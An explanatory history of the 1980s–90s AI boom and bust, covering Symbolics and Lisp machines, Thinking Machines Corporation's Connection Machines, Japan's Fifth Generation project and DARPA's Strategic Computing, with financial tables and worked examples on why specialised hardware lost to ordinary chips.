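# Thinking Machines Corporation and the AI boom and bust of the 1980s and 1990s

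## The AI boom of the 1980s and the fall of Symbolics

Thinking Machines Corporation was an American computer company that started in 1983 to build a parallel computer for artificial intelligence. It sold most of its machines to scientists instead, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1994. (Thinking Machines Lab, the subject of Dina (2026), in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*, is a different company, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer now leads.) People usually tell the story of Thinking Machines Corporation as part of an AI boom and bust, because its founder, Danny Hillis, came from the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the company operated while investment in AI rose and then fell. But Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, did not consider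 Thinking Machines directly part of the bubble. The company at the center of the bubble was Symbolics, which came out of the same laboratory in 1980 and failed in 1993.

### Expert systems, startups and the fear of Japan

AI in the early 1980s was mostly symbolic. Researchers represented objects and their relations as symbols, and wrote programs that reasoned by manipulating the symbols. Their favorite language was Lisp, short for "list processing", in which everything, including the program, is a list. According to *Symbolics, Inc*, a 1998 MIT case study by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, Lisp lists can grow and shrink while a program runs, and one program can write another and run it. This flexibility makes Lisp suitable for problems whose structure isn't known in advance.

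Expert systems brought business money into AI. These programs imitate a specialist by applying hand-written if-then rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote down candidate rules, ran them on test cases, and went back to the specialist when a chain of rules led to a wrong conclusion. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, helped physicians choose antibiotics. One of its rules named a particular bacterium as a possible cause if a meningitis patient had serious burns, the infection might be bacterial, and no organisms were visible in the stained culture.

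XCON, the showpiece expert system, turned customers' orders for VAX computers into manufacturing configurations at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, the first release had 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. DEC could afford this, since even at a generous guess of $200,000 each, the staff would have cost about $12 million a year. Most other buyers of expert systems had smaller problems and no such staff, and they found that they had to hire new experts to maintain the systems.

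Few people saw this coming in 1984. *Machinery of the Mind* (Johnson, 1984) describes Teknowledge and IntelliCorp showing some of the field's first commercial products at its annual convention. One veteran recalled that a new expert-system company seemed to form every week. Sales of expert systems reached $74 million in 1985, and forecasters in 1986 expected them to reach $800 million in 1990. Their forecasts for AI as a whole in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Phillips puts actual revenue at around $400 million, but warns that reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year.

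Governments also began funding AI, largely because they feared Japan, whose Fifth Generation project aimed to build parallel computers that reason by logic. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who helped create several early expert systems, campaigned for a massive American response. He had also co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. In 1983 DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research, began Strategic Computing, a program to develop machine intelligence for military use.

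An AI winter followed, a period in which funding for AI and public interest in it fall sharply after a boom. The name comes from "nuclear winter" and was already in use in 1984, when Drew McDermott of Yale used it in a warning to the field. Many histories count an earlier winter in the 1970s. The column in Communications of the ACM disputes this, on the grounds that the research community grew steadily through that decade, and dates the real winter from the late 1980s. By 2010, mentions of artificial intelligence in a large collection of English text had fallen to less than a third of their peak.

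### A computer built for Lisp

In the 1970s, programmers at the MIT laboratory shared computers. Dan Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, remembers fifteen researchers using one machine with a one-megahertz processor and two megabytes of memory. In 1974 Tom Knight, Richard Greenblatt and colleagues set out to build a computer for a single user, then a radical idea, with hardware designed to run Lisp. The second version worked well enough that Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Xerox asked for copies, but MIT did not want to become a manufacturer.

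Two companies came out of this in 1980. According to Weinreb's *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, Greenblatt wanted to run the company himself, without outside investors, and his colleagues doubted that he could. Greenblatt founded Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). Most of the others joined Symbolics under Russell Noftsker, a former administrator of the laboratory, who raised venture capital. How much MIT lost is still disputed. Phillips says fourteen of the laboratory's programmers joined Symbolics, while Weinreb counts four full-time and one half-time, and lists where the other founders came from.

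The special hardware helped partly by letting Lisp programs address more memory. A Lisp list is a chain of cells, and each cell holds two pointers, one to an item and one to the next cell. The PDP-10, the standard machine for Lisp in the 1970s, packed both pointers into a 36-bit word, 18 bits each. An 18-bit pointer can refer to only 2^18, or 262,144, places in memory, and a big expert system needed far more. The Symbolics 3600, the company's main product, could address about a gigabyte.

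The other part is checking data types and results. Add 2,147,483,647 to itself in the language C, and a typical machine of the time would return −2, because the true sum does not fit in the space allotted. Lisp returns 4,294,967,294. *The Lisp Machine* (Withington, 1991) uses this example to show the extra work Lisp requires. At every step, the system has to check whether both values are numbers, what kind they are, and whether the result fits. An ordinary processor needs extra instructions for each check. The 3600 attached a four-bit tag to every 32 bits of data to indicate its type, and its circuits read the tags while they did the arithmetic. Symbolics (1985) advertised the checking as free of overhead. The hardware also helped with garbage collection, the process of finding and reclaiming memory that a program no longer uses, which Lisp programs need constantly.

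Some of the gains are easy to verify. When Knight compiled the same short function for both machines, it took 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on the MIT Lisp machine. Other gains rest on the word of Noftsker, who was selling the machines. He told Graylin and colleagues that a programmer would be ten times as productive on a Symbolics as on the alternatives, but admitted that a well-written database ran faster on a VAX. According to the case study, customers doing work outside Lisp paid perhaps five times the price of a DEC machine for roughly the same performance.

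### From $114 million to Chapter 11

None of that hurt Symbolics for a few years. The company went public in November 1984. By the fall of 1985 it had more than 650 employees and over 1,500 installed systems, and for much of the period its main problem was building machines fast enough to meet demand. In 1986 it held 58 percent of a Lisp machine market worth about $200 million, far ahead of LMI, Texas Instruments and Xerox.

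Then sales fell. Graylin and colleagues give these revenues, in millions of dollars, for fiscal years that began around July of the previous calendar year:

| Fiscal year | Machines and other products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Product sales dropped by 45 percent in two years. Service revenue doubled, but the increase offset little more than a quarter of the drop in product sales.

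Symbolics's profits fell faster than its revenue. In the last quarter of 1985 it made a profit of $3.1 million. A year later, Tech Monitor reported that the company had just lost $18.1 million in a single quarter, after charges, and was laying off 160 people, 17 percent of its staff. The loss for fiscal 1987 was more than $25 million, according to an IEEE news article that Horton (1988) reposted in *Re: Symbolics stock*, and by the following spring the company had lost money for six quarters in a row. Tech Monitor reported that in January 1988 Symbolics announced another cut, this time about 10 percent of its remaining staff of roughly 730.

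At the same time, Symbolics's top managers disagreed about strategy. Brian Sear, who arrived as chief operating officer in December 1986, wanted to cut research and sell software separately from hardware, as part of a plan to match the broad marketing of the workstation maker Sun Microsystems. Noftsker wanted new high-end machines. According to the case study, the board forced both men out in January 1988, but Phillips writes that they resigned. Later chief executives tried plug-in Lisp boards for other companies' computers, and then software. Symbolics filed for Chapter 11 protection on January 27, 1993. Two and a half years later, a finance company bought substantially all of its assets for about $535,000, roughly the 1988 price of four of its top machines. Unsecured creditors had filed claims of about $11.7 million, but according to the motion to close the case, included in Symbolics (1996),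 there was nothing left to pay them.

### How ordinary machines caught up

Phillips traces a standing problem for makers of special-purpose hardware to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every 18 months, which people commonly read as a doubling of speed. A special-purpose machine gives up general usefulness to be fast at one job, and its maker charges extra for that. The extra must also pay for the next design, but it comes from few buyers. Symbolics built only a couple of thousand 3600-type machines, while Intel and Motorola could spread the cost of a new processor over a vastly larger market, and Sun bought the finished processors. Withington, who worked at Symbolics, conceded that Lisp machines always lagged a few hardware generations behind because only older technology was affordable at such low volumes.

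A worked example shows how quickly this bites. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose a Lisp machine runs Lisp five times as fast as an ordinary workstation and then stands still, while the workstation doubles in speed every 18 months. After t years the workstation is 2^(t/1.5) times as fast as it was. It draws level when

2^(t/1.5) = 5, so t = 1.5 × log₂ 5 ≈ 1.5 × 2.32 ≈ 3.5 years.

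Symbolics was also improving its machines. If it had doubled their speed every three years, the same lead would have lasted about seven years. But the company was chronically late. The 3600 arrived about a year behind schedule and the next generation about two years behind. On these assumptions, a two-year delay alone would let competitors gain a factor of 2.5 in speed.

The 3600 series compares even less favorably when price is taken into account. In 1988 a 3600-series machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a Sun that ran Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000. If the $36,000 machine was five times as fast as the Sun, it offered only about twice the speed per dollar, and at constant prices that advantage would disappear in a year and a half.

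Weinreb points to new techniques that made Lisp run decently on conventional processors, "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes". He also stresses that the workstation makers shared an operating system, Unix. Programs could be moved from one Unix machine to another without much trouble, so no workstation maker had to write all its software itself, whereas Symbolics wrote all of its own, down to the mail program.

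Ordinary machines became faster at Lisp later than the sales figures would suggest. The IEEE article of May 1988 still put the best Lisp machines ahead of workstations. In July 1991 Withington maintained that they matched or beat the newest ordinary processors on Lisp benchmarks, and that even the companies selling Lisp for those processors admitted it. He had a product to defend, but his company had by his own estimate shrunk to a sixth of its peak size. By 1999 a DEC Alpha could emulate a Symbolics machine in software at about the speed of Symbolics' own chips. Phillips describes customers switching once a general-purpose chip matches the specialized one, but most Lisp machine customers left well before that, for slower machines that cost much less and also ran the rest of their software.

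### Why Symbolics fell

Graylin and colleagues put most of the blame on Symbolics itself. Almost everyone they interviewed had a different idea of the company's purpose. The research staff set the agenda and treated sales as a way of paying for research. When no supplier made a good enough monitor, the engineers built their own, which led them to work on window systems and laser printers. The company also spent money on lavish offices and company cars. Alarmed investors then forced cuts to the wrong things, including a project with Intel to run Lisp programs on cheap ordinary computers. In 1986, at the top of the market, Symbolics signed ten-year leases on space in Massachusetts and Los Angeles that it turned out not to need and struggled to sublet.

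Weinreb accepts nearly all of this, and adds that colleagues thought employees who doubted the value of special hardware "just didn't get it". Yet bad management cannot be the main explanation, because everybody else in the business failed too, despite having different owners and very different budgets. LMI went bankrupt in April 1987. Xerox moved its Lisp machines into a new company in 1988 and had to close it in 1989. Texas Instruments could afford to lose money on AI, and did in 1987, according to Tech Monitor's *Texas Instruments 1987 net sales declined moderately*, though that result also included industrial automation and the bankruptcy of a customer, presumably LMI. Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp machine in 1991. Knight, who helped found Symbolics but stayed at MIT, thought its management was mediocre at best, but told Phillips that better management would probably have struggled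 too.

With better managers, Symbolics might have survived as a smaller company that sold software. Between 1986 and 1988, many potential customers wanted only its programming tools but could not buy them without the machine. The company did not switch fully to software until 1993. The four best-known expert-system software firms also ran into serious trouble, but all of them still existed in some form in 1999.

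The AI winter reduced demand for Symbolics' machines, but the company's decline had already begun. Many of its customers were researchers who depended on government grants, and DARPA cut its AI spending in the late 1980s. (The case study attributes much of this money to the "Star Wars" missile defense program. Weinreb thinks that is wrong, but that the argument works if "Star Wars" is replaced with DARPA.) However, Weinreb places the backlash against expert systems around 1988, and Symbolics had its $18.1 million quarter in the summer of 1986. At the time, Tech Monitor blamed a rush by AI software companies, including Carnegie Group, to rewrite their tools in C so that they would run on ordinary machines. This suggests that demand for expert systems was moving to cheaper hardware, not disappearing. The winter then removed the buyers who might have paid for a recovery.

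The insiders disagree most about the market. Withington says Lisp machines were always a small, esoteric business and that Symbolics was doing surprisingly well by startup standards. He thinks the trouble came when the company tried to sell to people who did not care about Lisp, and when customers came to see both AI and the machine as "snake oil." Weinreb argues that the niche was never going to be enough. Symbolics knew it had to reach people who would run finished applications without writing any Lisp, but only one software company, the design-tool maker ICAD, ever sold a product that needed a Symbolics machine.

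The prices support Weinreb's account. A Symbolics machine went from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, so the company had to sell three and a half times as many to keep its hardware revenue steady. By 1988 there were some 7,000 Lisp machines, and one industry newsletter suggested that they might outnumber the experienced Lisp programmers. Weinreb calls that hyperbole, and it probably is. But to support more than 900 employees and two ten-year leases, Symbolics needed the number of Lisp programmers to grow several times over, and the number did not grow that much.

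## Thinking Machines Corporation, 1983 to 1994

Despite its special hardware, a Lisp machine had a single processor that carried out one instruction at a time, and all data had to travel from memory to the processor and back. By the early 1980s computers were spending much of their time moving data this way. Danny Hillis, then a graduate student at the MIT laboratory that Symbolics came out of, saw no reason to keep processors and memory apart, since both were now made from the same kind of silicon chip. In 1981 he proposed the Connection Machine, which would put a small processor beside each piece of memory.

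### One instruction, 65,536 processors

The first full-size Connection Machine had 65,536 processors. Each worked on one bit at a time and had 4,096 bits of memory, enough for about 500 letters of text. An ordinary computer, usually a Lisp machine, held the program and sent every instruction to all the processors at once. Each processor either carried out the instruction on its own data or skipped it, depending on its internal state.

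A picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so each of the Connection Machine's processors can hold one. A program can smooth the picture by giving each pixel the average brightness of its four neighbors. An ordinary computer fetches four values, adds them and divides by four, and repeats this for each of the 65,536 pixels. The Connection Machine goes through the routine once, for all the pixels at the same time. Each addition takes longer, because adding two eight-bit numbers one bit at a time takes about eight operations instead of one. If both machines perform operations at the same rate, the Connection Machine is still 65,536 ÷ 8, or about 8,000, times faster.

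Processors also had to exchange data over longer distances. Each chip held 16 processors, so the full machine of 65,536 processors had 4,096 chips. Each chip had direct links to 12 others, in a pattern that let a message reach any chip in at most 12 steps (2^12 = 4,096). These links greatly shortened some large calculations. An ordinary computer needs 65,535 additions in a row to add up 65,536 numbers. On the Connection Machine, pairs of processors added their numbers simultaneously, then the resulting sums were added in pairs, and so on until the total was ready after 16 rounds.

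Hillis mainly had in mind semantic networks, which represent knowledge as a web of concepts and the relations between them, such as "a canary is a bird". With one concept per processor, a search can spread along thousands of links at once. Searches like this mostly compare short symbols and follow pointers, which one-bit processors do well. They are much less suited to scientific arithmetic, because a number with a fractional part usually takes 32 bits or more, and multiplying two such numbers bit by bit takes hundreds of operations.

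The ICL DAP, a British machine already on the market, used the same basic plan, with 4,096 simple processors. Hillis wanted far more, eventually a million, and for a different purpose. In a brochure quoted in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes, 1995), the company looked forward to "a machine that will be proud of us."

### Private money and a cautious contract

Such a machine was too expensive for a university laboratory. In 1983 Hillis and his teacher Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, started a company with Sheryl Handler, who ran a consulting firm and had helped start a genetic-engineering company. They had no business plan, but Handler knew William Paley, the founder of the broadcaster CBS, and he and other investors eventually put in $16 million.

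DARPA was already paying for Hillis's research at MIT, and early in 1984 it gave the company a two-year, $3 million contract for a prototype with about 16,000 processors. DARPA could order the full-size version for another $1.65 million. Stephen Squires, who ran DARPA's parallel computing projects, wanted to avoid a repeat of ILLIAC IV, an earlier parallel computer that DARPA had funded. ILLIAC IV had combined a new overall design with new processors, memory and circuit boards. Its cost rose from $8 million to $31 million, and it reached a twentieth of the planned speed. According to Gilliam, who writes histories of DARPA projects, Squires therefore wanted each project to try only about one new technology at a time.

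The Connection Machine's new element was parallelism on a huge scale, and everything else was deliberately plain. DARPA did not allow its first parallel machines to have hardware for floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers with fractions), which would have added expense and which AI programs supposedly did not need. This cautious approach helped Thinking Machines finish the prototype in May 1985, six weeks early, and the full-size machine by the end of the year.

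### From AI to science

The company put this machine, the CM-1, on sale in the spring of 1986. Taubes gives its price as $5 million, but the Computer History Museum's *CM-1* puts it at $2.5 million. Few AI laboratories could afford either price. Most scientists could not use the machine because it lacked floating-point hardware and did not run Fortran, the language of most scientific programs.

The machine also disappointed the AI researchers it was meant for. According to *Thinking Machines Corporation*, an MIT course paper based partly on interviews with the company's staff, it lost its advantage when a concept in a semantic network needed more than a processor's 4,096 bits of memory. Gerard Salton of Cornell tried searching documents on it and reported "horrible" results. Data could enter only through the front-end Lisp machine, which was slow. Craig Stanfill, an engineer in the company's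 own AI group, found that floating-point arithmetic would help with a method of reasoning from stored examples, contrary to the assumption that AI needed only symbols.

Sources disagree on how many CM-1s the company sold. Taubes and the Computer History Museum's *Thinking Machines Corporation (TMC)* give seven, while Gilliam gives about twelve. Seven seems more likely, because Taubes says DARPA subsidized most of the sales, and *High Performance Computing* (1993), a General Accounting Office (GAO) audit for Congress, lists four CM-1s that DARPA helped to place. Four would be most of the sales if the total was seven, but not if it was about twelve.

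According to the course paper, Hillis realized that the AI market *Fortune* magazine had promised did not exist, and that he had been "personally naive" about the difficulty of common-sense reasoning. The staff disagreed about what to do next. Some wanted to stay with AI, while Stanfill and David Waltz, the head of the AI group, wanted to work on searching business databases. Management favored scientific computing, which already had customers with money.

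The result was the CM-2. Taubes dates it to April 1986, but the course paper dates its announcement to April 1987. The later date must be right, because the course paper cites a proposal for the machine that the company sent to DARPA in August 1986. The CM-2 ran Fortran and had 2,048 floating-point units, one for every 32 of the old processors, with a special circuit to translate between them. It could perform 2.5 billion floating-point operations per second, or 2.5 gigaflops. The Christian Science Monitor (1990) reported that the machines were in demand at $2 million to $10 million each.

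Scientists bought the CM-2 largely for its floating-point units, which Hillis had not originally planned. Waltz told Taubes that many early customers did most of their computing on these units and ignored the one-bit processors around which Hillis had designed the machine. The one-bit processors were also slowing the machine down. The company then rewrote the system software for a later version, the CM-200, to "get the bit processors out of the way", and its programs ran three to five times as fast.

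The company also changed how it described itself. In brochures from around 1986, it said it was devoted to parallel processing and AI. A 1989 press release mentioned "business and science" but not AI.

### A peak after the Lisp machines had gone

Thinking Machines made its first profit in 1989. By then LMI had gone bankrupt, Xerox was closing its Lisp machine company, and Symbolics had been shrinking for three years. The collapse of the Lisp machine market did not take Thinking Machines down, because it had found other customers in time. These are its results, in millions of dollars, for the years with published figures:

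| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 45 | +0.7 |
| 1990 | 65 | +1 |
| 1992 | 91.6 | −17 |
| 1993 | about 83 | −20 |

The figures for the first two years come from Taubes and Gilliam, and those for the last two from Tech Monitor (1994). In 1990 the company led the market for parallel supercomputers, and larger computer makers wanted to merge or partner with it. Handler turned them all down and also rejected the idea of going public.

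Thinking Machines had its greatest technical success when it was already losing money. The first TOP500 list, published in June 1993, ranked the world's fastest computers by how quickly they solved a large system of linear equations. According to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*, a CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory came first, at 59.7 gigaflops, and the company had built five of the top ten machines.

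### The CM-5 and the end of the subsidies

The CM-5 grew out of a new federal effort to build much faster computers for scientific problems. The effort's most prominent goal was a machine capable of one teraflops, a trillion floating-point operations per second. DARPA, the lead agency, gave Thinking Machines an initial $12 million to build a scaled-down version by 1992.

Other companies had meanwhile started building supercomputers from the cheap microprocessors used in workstations. These machines had fewer processors than a Connection Machine, but each processor was far more powerful, and the machines could run existing software. Hillis accepted this approach for the CM-5 after 18 months of internal argument. The CM-5 at Los Alamos had 1,024 standard SuperSPARC chips, according to TOP500's *CM-5/1024*. The CM-5 was slower than the CM-2 when the company announced it in October 1991. The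 company shipped some of the first machines with older chips because the intended ones were not ready.

Symbolics had faced the same pressure from standard chips. Thinking Machines did adopt them, but it then had to compete on its network and software against companies such as Intel, which made its own processors. Thinking Machines' lead in speed lasted only months. TOP500 (1994) shows an Intel machine at 143.4 gigaflops and a Fujitsu machine at 124 gigaflops the following June, both more than twice as fast as the best CM-5. The Fujitsu had only 140 processors, each about 15 times as fast on this test as a CM-5 processor.

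The company's political support had also weakened. In August 1991 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that DARPA had subsidized the sale of about 24 Connection Machines, in some cases paying the whole price. According to Taubes, the subsidies came to $55 million, or 20 percent of the company's revenue to date. That would put total revenue at $275 million, which looks high given revenue of $45 million in 1989 and $65 million in 1990, so the true share may have been larger. Competitors were furious, and Taubes writes that an embarrassed Bush administration ended the arrangement.

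GAO's audit of May 1993 also lists 24 Connection Machines that DARPA placed with researchers, but three are CM-5s dated between November 1992 and January 1993, so this cannot be the newspaper's list. The prices in GAO's table, including upgrades, add up to only about $30 million. DARPA paid roughly half of that, and the Navy, NASA and the missile defense program paid the rest. The table also shows that DARPA kept helping the company after 1991, though with much less of its own money. It paid about $1.1 million of the $10.6 million for the three CM-5s.

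The GAO auditors did not object to giving researchers early copies of new machines, but they did object to how many DARPA had placed and to its choice of suppliers. Researchers and manufacturers told them that two or three copies at key sites were enough to test a new design. DARPA had placed 24 Connection Machines and 44 Intel machines, and none from the two companies' main rivals. Osuna and Weingarten (1993), in *GAO Criticizes ARPA on Architecture Research*, noted that GAO cleared the agency of serious misconduct.

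GAO's criticism of the software was more damaging to companies selling parallel computers. Programmers often had to work out for themselves how processors should exchange data, and they had few tools for finding errors. By then, these machines had outperformed conventional supercomputers on only a few applications. One NASA official had heard opinions of the CM-5 ranging from "terrific" to "atrocious", but had seen no measurements to support either.

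### Bankruptcy

A new president arrived in early 1993. Handler stayed on as chief executive at first but later lost that post too. By the summer of 1994 the company had reportedly not sold a single machine that year, and paychecks were late. On August 15, according to a trade report relayed in *Thinking Machines Cuts Staff by Third/Reorganizes Under Chapter 11* (Farber, 1994), the company was laying off about a third of its 425 employees and preparing to seek protection from its creditors. It filed for bankruptcy two days later. Thinking Machines Corporation (1995) dated its own filing to August 1994, so Gilliam and one Computer History Museum page are wrong to put the bankruptcy in 1993.

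The company stopped making computers. Tech Monitor reported that the company had 180 staff when it filed its reorganization plan in November 1995, and that it intended to sell software for other companies' machines. Its first product after the reorganization searched business databases for useful patterns, much as Waltz and Stanfill had wanted to do years before.

### Why the company failed

The end of the Cold War, which people often blamed at the time, explains only part of Thinking Machines' failure. Defense cuts made business harder for every supercomputer maker, but they do not explain why Intel and Fujitsu overtook the CM-5. When the supercomputer maker Cray Computer went bankrupt in March 1995, the Los Angeles Times (1995) noted that the Pentagon had lost interest in experimental supercomputers and that two other manufacturers had recently filed for bankruptcy. But Thinking Machines'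 revenue kept growing until 1992, three years after the Berlin Wall fell, and in fiscal 1993 the federal program for faster computers had a budget of about $800 million, of which DARPA controlled $275 million. A commentary of the time, *Cash-Starved Cray Computer Closes, Seeks Chapter 11* (1995), argued that supercomputing was thriving but had moved away from expensive, delicate machines.

Taubes blames the managers, and the accounts largely support him. He says the CM-5 "wasn't selling" in 1992, yet that was the company's best year for sales. The trouble was on the other side of the ledger. Between 1990 and 1992 revenue rose by about $27 million while a $1 million profit became a $17 million loss, so costs must have risen by about $45 million, or 70 percent. (Some of this may have been one-off charges.)

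Rent was one of those costs. After its first profit, of $700,000, the company signed a ten-year lease at $6 million a year. It paid $37 a square foot, while the software company Lotus, almost across the street, paid $8. At Lotus's rate, the same space would have cost about $1.3 million a year. The $4.7 million difference is more than a quarter of the 1992 loss. The lease also hurt the company at the end, when Sun and IBM showed interest in the business but did not want its debts, which included $36 million in future rent.

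Taubes is less convincing on strategy. He treats selling to businesses as the obvious move, and reports Hillis's complaint that there was more money in "handling Wal-Mart's inventory" than in studying how the universe began. American Express had bought two Connection Machines, so there was some demand, but Gilliam points out that the machines were hard to program and broke down more often than corporate customers would tolerate. Taubes also presents Howard Resnikoff, an early research director, as the realist who wanted a more general machine and lost the argument, but in the course paper Resnikoff is one of those who wanted to stay with AI after the CM-1 failed to sell. The CM-1's lack of floating-point hardware, which greatly limited its market, was DARPA's requirement as well as Hillis's preference.

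That leads to another explanation, that DARPA's support sheltered the company from its customers. Henry Burkhardt, the founder of the rival Kendall Square Research, said that vendors who got government money had "no interest in solving customers' problems". Burkhardt was hardly neutral, but Lewis Tucker, a research director at Thinking Machines, said something similar: "Our charter was to build an interesting machine." Only about 10 percent of the company's machines went to commercial customers. (This share goes with Gilliam's total of 125 machines sold. Another count is 150, but 125 is the safer figure to use with it.)

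Still, Intel received the same kind of help, with more of its machines placed, and by 1994 it had the fastest computer in the world. Intel also had a huge chip business that supported it and kept it in touch with ordinary buyers. The help was dangerous for Thinking Machines because the company had nothing else to sell, depended on the help, and spent as though it would last.

Gilliam attributes the company's problems to how it raised money. DARPA wanted to advance the technology, while private investors wanted a return, and a company that serves one will often disappoint the other. He thinks Thinking Machines might have lasted if it had relied on DARPA alone at first, spent carefully, and turned to investors once it had a product closer to what the market wanted. This explanation works well for the years up to 1990, when the company kept DARPA happy and neglected business customers. It is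 weaker as advice, because a company with no other backer would have been even more exposed when the subsidies became a scandal. Gilliam admits that politics might have turned against the company anyway.

The best explanation for the company's failure combines its managers' decisions with the arrival of standard chips. Until about 1990, Thinking Machines had a product that few others could match. After that, it faced larger companies with similar machines, and its own was late. A merger in 1990 would have given it the money to survive one bad product. Instead it competed alone, with costs that only a great success could have covered.

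Gilliam also argues that DARPA, unlike the investors, got what it paid for. For $4.65 million it received two working prototypes ahead of schedule, which showed that a computer with tens of thousands of processors was practical. In 1986 it added $3.8 million, mainly to improve the software and storage and to train users. The project looks like a bargain at that price, especially next to ILLIAC IV. The subsidized sales are harder to justify. They cost several times as much, and GAO found that the later CM-2s and CM-200s were essentially refinements of the CM-1. DARPA had also hoped for machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and the Connection Machine did not bring those much closer.

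## Two government programs: Japan's Fifth Generation and US Strategic Computing

DARPA supported Thinking Machines as part of Strategic Computing, a program it had promoted to Congress partly as a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, begun in 1982. The Japanese project cost less than half as much. Its researchers built the complete system they had planned, from the processors up to the applications, but no company wanted to sell it. Strategic Computing never produced a complete system, though the US military used several of the parts it developed.

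### A computer that reasons by logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted to strengthen the country's computer industry and show that Japan could do more than copy foreign inventions. Engineers commonly grouped computers into four generations by their electronic parts. The fifth was to differ mainly in its purpose, "knowledge information processing", which meant storing facts and rules and drawing conclusions from them. *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (Fuchi, 1987) describes high-quality machine translation as a typical use. Kazuhiro Fuchi directed the research at a new central laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), where most of the staff were engineers on loan from computer companies.

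ICOT based everything on logic programming. In most languages a programmer writes out the steps the computer should take. In a logic program the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them:

- Rule: X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z.
- Inference: Aiko is a parent of Ken, and Ken is a parent of Yumi, so Aiko is a grandparent of Yumi.

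The rules of an expert system have much the same form. Robert Kowalski, a leading advocate of the approach, also saw uses for it in databases and in specifying what software should do. In *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* (Kowalski, 2009), he adds that logic programs suit parallel computers. The rule above does not specify the order of the work, so a computer looking for Aiko's grandchildren can check each of her children on a different processor.

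Prolog, the best-known logic language, tries one possibility at a time and backs up when it reaches a dead end. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes how ICOT moved from Prolog to a new language, KL1, when it combined logic with parallelism. Each rule in KL1 begins with a test, and once a rule passes, the computer commits to it and never goes back to try another. This makes it easier to keep many processors busy without them undoing each other's work, but KL1 loses Prolog's automatic search through alternatives. The name "kernel language" reflected a wish to restore the search later, but KL1 kept its basic design to the end of the project.

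### The inference machines

ICOT started with a single-processor computer, the sequential inference machine. Its engineers then linked several of these processors into a parallel prototype, *Multi-PSI*, and had to design only the network controller from scratch. The final parallel inference machines came in five designs, the largest with up to 512 processors, according to AIST's *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*. They had special instructions and tagged data to speed up KL1, as Lisp machines did for Lisp.

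*What is PIM?*, a fact sheet written while engineers were still building the machines, gives 300,000 to 600,000 reductions per second for one processor. A reduction is roughly one application of a rule, and the test program only joined two lists. The sheet also gives about 250 million per second for all 512 processors. This looks like a multiplication (512 × 490,000 ≈ 250 million) rather than a measurement, and it assumes that the processors never wait for each other.

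The project's target of 100 million inferences per second is a more reliable figure. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) confirms that the researchers reached it. That was about 10,000 times the speed of logic machines in 1983, according to an American plan from that year described in *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002).

ICOT also wrote the machines' software. The operating system had about 133,000 lines of code, nearly all in KL1. The applications included legal reasoning, analysis of genetic data, chip design and natural language, according to the closing report published by JIPDEC, a Japanese computing association. The project ended with fiscal 1992, after eleven years. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young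 engineers.

### What the foreign evaluators thought

In June 1992 several foreign computer scientists who knew ICOT's work well, but were hardly neutral, wrote evaluations for it. Wolfgang Bibel of the Technical University Darmstadt had shared Fuchi's vision of logic since 1979 and admitted that his judgment might be biased. He called the project an outstanding success. He wrote that, for the first time, a single language was used to design both the hardware and the software, and that some programs achieved speedups nearly equal to the number of processors. He also thought ICOT had proved that logic makes software production more efficient "by orders of magnitude". He based this on how much software ICOT had written in about two and a half years, but nobody had written the same programs in another language for comparison.

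Ehud Shapiro, who had written a report on the project ten years earlier, was more careful. Shapiro (1992), *Report*, agrees that ICOT reached its technological goals, but says its applications showed only that logic programming was practical, not that it was better. ICOT had developed the applications "in an artificial setup", and Shapiro wanted people who needed such programs to write them.

Evan Tick of the University of Oregon, who had worked at ICOT for a year, was most impressed by the people it trained. *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992) states that ICOT produced an unusual number of PhDs and several professors, and got engineers from rival companies talking to each other and to foreigners. Some engineers even left their employers, at a time when Japanese companies expected people to stay for life. Tick described these views, which came from working with the people concerned, as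 unsubstantiated opinions.

Nobody claimed that the project was a commercial success. Bibel wrote that an economist would have to judge it a total failure for now, because its economic impact was "probably close to zero". *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) blames Japanese companies for refusing to turn ICOT's hardware into products. They had good reason to refuse, because ordinary microprocessors were getting faster every year, as Tick noted, and Bibel conceded that they could catch up before a specialized machine was ready. Symbolics had already lost most of its customers to the same competition, and its Lisp machines at least ran a language that many programmers knew.

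MITI gave the software away. Bibel warned that this would achieve little until the software ran on standard computers, and Shapiro thought it would die without continuing support. A follow-on project moved KL1 to ordinary Unix machines, and ICOT closed in 1995. The project did most of what its engineers had promised, and did it with parallel computing, which was hard. But the software had no outside users, so MITI never learned whether logic was a good basis for a computer industry.

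### Selling Strategic Computing

In September 1982, Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, proposed what became Strategic Computing, arguing that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. In the end, Strategic Computing cost about $1 billion, well over twice as much as the Fifth Generation project.

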